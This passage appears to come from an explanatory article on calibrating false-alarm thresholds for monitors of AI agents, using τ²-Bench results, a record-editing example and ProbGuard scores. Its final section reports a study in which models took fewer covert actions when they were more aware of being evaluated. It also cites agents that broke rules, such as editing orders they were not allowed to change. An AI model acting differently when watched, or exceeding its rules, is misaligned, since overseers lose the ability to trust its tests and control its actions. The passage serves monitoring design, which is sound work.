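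On τ²-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, average false-alarm rates were between 10.8% and 13.1% for all six warning horizons. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns an average over calibration sets. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. All six results also come from the same data split, so an unlucky split could have raised them all.

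Calibrating on successful runs would help the record-editing company too, because an ordinary envelope treats frequent mistakes as normal. If reviewers approve 150 of the 199 episodes, the company can set the threshold at the 136th smallest score among those 150. On average, at most 10% of future acceptable runs will then breach the envelope, and mistakes will no longer raise the threshold. The result depends on what the reviewers check. Huang and colleagues tested 265 customer-service runs that their benchmark counted as successful and found that 21 had broken a rule, for example by changing an order whose status no longer allowed it.

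The same procedure would limit false alarms for any monitor that outputs a numerical score. For ProbGuard, the score could be the highest estimated risk at any point in a run. Nine safe runs outside the training data would be enough for α = 0.1, compared with hundreds or thousands for ProbGuard's own guarantee. The two guarantees cover different quantities, since a limit on false alarms doesn't give an operator the probability of harm.

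### Agents that recognize a test

Calibrating on test runs assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports causal evidence against this. The models studied took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being evaluated, and more when they were less aware. Test runs and deployed runs are then not exchangeable, even if the tasks are identical.

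If such an agent behaves differently in 20% of real episodes and breaches the envelope in all of those episodes, coverage falls from 90% to 72%. More test runs don't help, because the behavior doesn't occur in them. The company should calibrate on episodes from real use where it can, and treat an envelope based on replays as provisional until enough real episodes confirm it.
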